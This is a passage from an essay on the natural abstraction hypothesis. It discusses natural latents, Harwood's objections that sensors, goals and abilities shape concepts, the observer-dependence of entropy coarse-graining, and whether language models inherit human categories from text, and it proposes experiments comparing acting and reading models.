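A later version of the theory defines a *natural latent* as a quantity that meets two conditions, at least approximately: once you know the quantity, knowing one part of the system tells you nothing more about the others, and you can work out the quantity from any single part. For example, suppose several people each toss the same bent coin a thousand times. If you know the coin's probability of landing heads, one person's results tell you nothing more about another's, and any one person's results are enough to estimate that probability. Wentworth's theorems show that agents with different models of the same data can translate natural latents into each other's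 terms.

This argument does not mention what an agent can do, but a new tool can change which details matter far away. With a Whifnium piston, for example, the difference between the two kinds of argon can lift a weight on the other side of the room. Even someone who has no Whifnium then needs to know more about the gas to predict whether the weight will rise. Agents with different repertoires should therefore diverge less in their causal categories when they live in the same world, because each has to predict the effects of what the others do.

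### Different cameras, goals and levers

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that minds share abstractions almost entirely because they are similar to each other. If two agents have the same goals and the same freedom to act, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first is likely to form the concept "blue". Harwood suspects that any abstraction could be removed in this way, by changing an agent's sensors.

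Harwood adds that agents may need similar environments, constraints and goals to converge. In one example, two agents can move a cursor around a grid of 36 squares and turn each square black or white. The first earns points for a black top half and a white bottom half, the second for a white rim and a black middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will need the categories "top" and "bottom", and the second "rim" and "middle". The two pairs cut across each other, since the top half contains ten rim squares and eight middle ones.

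The two agents have the same actions, so their goals explain the difference. Harwood's list of conditions does not include similar abilities, but they would belong there by the same reasoning. An agent whose cursor could not enter the left half of the grid would have no reason to keep track of the colours there. If the hypothesis applies only to agents that are alike in all these ways, it supports few conclusions about an AI system with very different abilities.

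A defender of the hypothesis replied that agents can converge without similar senses, although those with very different senses may need to be more capable first. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. The defender agreed that the hypothesis would be in doubt if broadly capable agents with different goals or constraints failed to converge. On this view, natural abstractions form a fixed, discrete set, and less capable agents would use only some of them.

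People learned to transmit radio waves as well as detect them, so radio
widened their repertoire of interventions and improved their observation. On this view, an AI system with a wider repertoire would use natural abstractions that people have not needed yet, which is compatible with the splitting result. Its categories could still cut across ours if limited memory made it swap one natural abstraction for another, as the agent with two levers swapped u for v.

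Another participant in the discussion connected the hypothesis more directly to intervention, arguing that a few levers control much of what happens in the long run, so agents with long-term goals will all want to control them. Very capable agents might then end up with similar repertoires of interventions, and therefore similar concepts, even if they started with different bodies. This argument is weaker if one agent finds an important lever that others cannot reach.

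In a further reply, Harwood's two agents share the same grid. Each then has to predict which squares the other will change, and so has a reason to learn the other's categories. By the same reasoning, an AI system that works among people has a reason to learn human concepts even if its own actions do not require them. However, it might use those concepts only to predict people and use different ones to decide what to do.

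In 2026 a critic argued that even the best example of a natural abstraction, the gas, depends on the observer. To calculate entropy in classical statistical mechanics, physicists divide the continuous range of possible positions and velocities into cells, a step called *coarse-graining*, and the laws governing the molecules do not determine how to divide it.

The size of the cells is a fairly minor problem. Halving every cell adds the same amount to the entropy of any two states with the same number of molecules, so their difference in entropy does not change. The choice of large-scale variables is a more serious problem, as the two kinds of argon illustrate. Myrvold's definition of entropy suggests a middle position, in which two agents with different repertoires can describe the same gas with different variables and both descriptions are objective.

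### Categories inherited from text

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks that learn from different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Milano and Nolfi describe earlier work in which a linear transformation could turn a text-only model's representations into those of a model that had also learned from images. Their own experiment extends such comparisons to action. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses comparisons from research on children's concepts, brain recordings and smell, and notes that how items cluster can reveal deep differences as well as similarities.

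The amount of convergence also depends on how researchers measure it. When they measured the overlap between lists, BLIP was almost as close to Milano and Nolfi's action network as the language models were. But BLIP matched the network only slightly better than random numbers did when they rotated one system's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible.

A bigger problem is that these networks learned mostly from things people made. People pick up cups by the handle, so they have a word for that part, and they write about handles that break or get too hot. A model that predicts such sentences has to represent handles, even though it has never lifted a cup. The category exists partly because people have hands, and the model learned it from text. Training on images has the same problem, because people choose what to photograph and write the captions.

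Human concepts are part of a language model's environment. The idea of a handle connects distant passages in a repair manual, and a reader could infer it from many of them. "Handle" might therefore be close to a natural latent of human writing, whether or not it is a natural way to divide up the physical world.

Both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the repertoire hypothesis can therefore explain why language models have human-like concepts. Like the evidence from people born without hands, the results count against the idea that an agent needs human abilities of its own to acquire such concepts, but they do not show whether human abilities shaped the concepts in the first place. If people rarely write about movements, the inheritance of concepts from human writing could even explain why models do worst with them.

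AlphaZero partly avoids this problem, because it developed many human chess concepts without learning from human games. But people invented chess, and AlphaZero has the same moves as human players. A stronger test would use a system that learned from unlabelled measurements and had abilities that people lack. Even then, people would probably have designed the instruments and decided what to measure.

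Researchers could also change what a language model can do while keeping its earlier training text the same. They could train one copy to operate software and give another copy written accounts of the same operations. Both copies could then take the odd-one-out test with files and commands instead of cows and milk jugs. Two files might look alike to a reader, but the acting copy might have learned that it can undo changes to only one of them. If acting itself affects how a model categorizes things, that copy should separate the files more sharply than the copy that only read about them.

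None of the experiments described here makes this comparison. The models that Xu and Du tested only answered questions, while Milano and Nolfi's network acted but never learned from ordinary text, so these studies don't show whether learning to use software changes a language model's concepts. The proposed test would not completely rule out inherited human categories either, because people design most software for other people and divide its actions into categories such as "file" and "folder".
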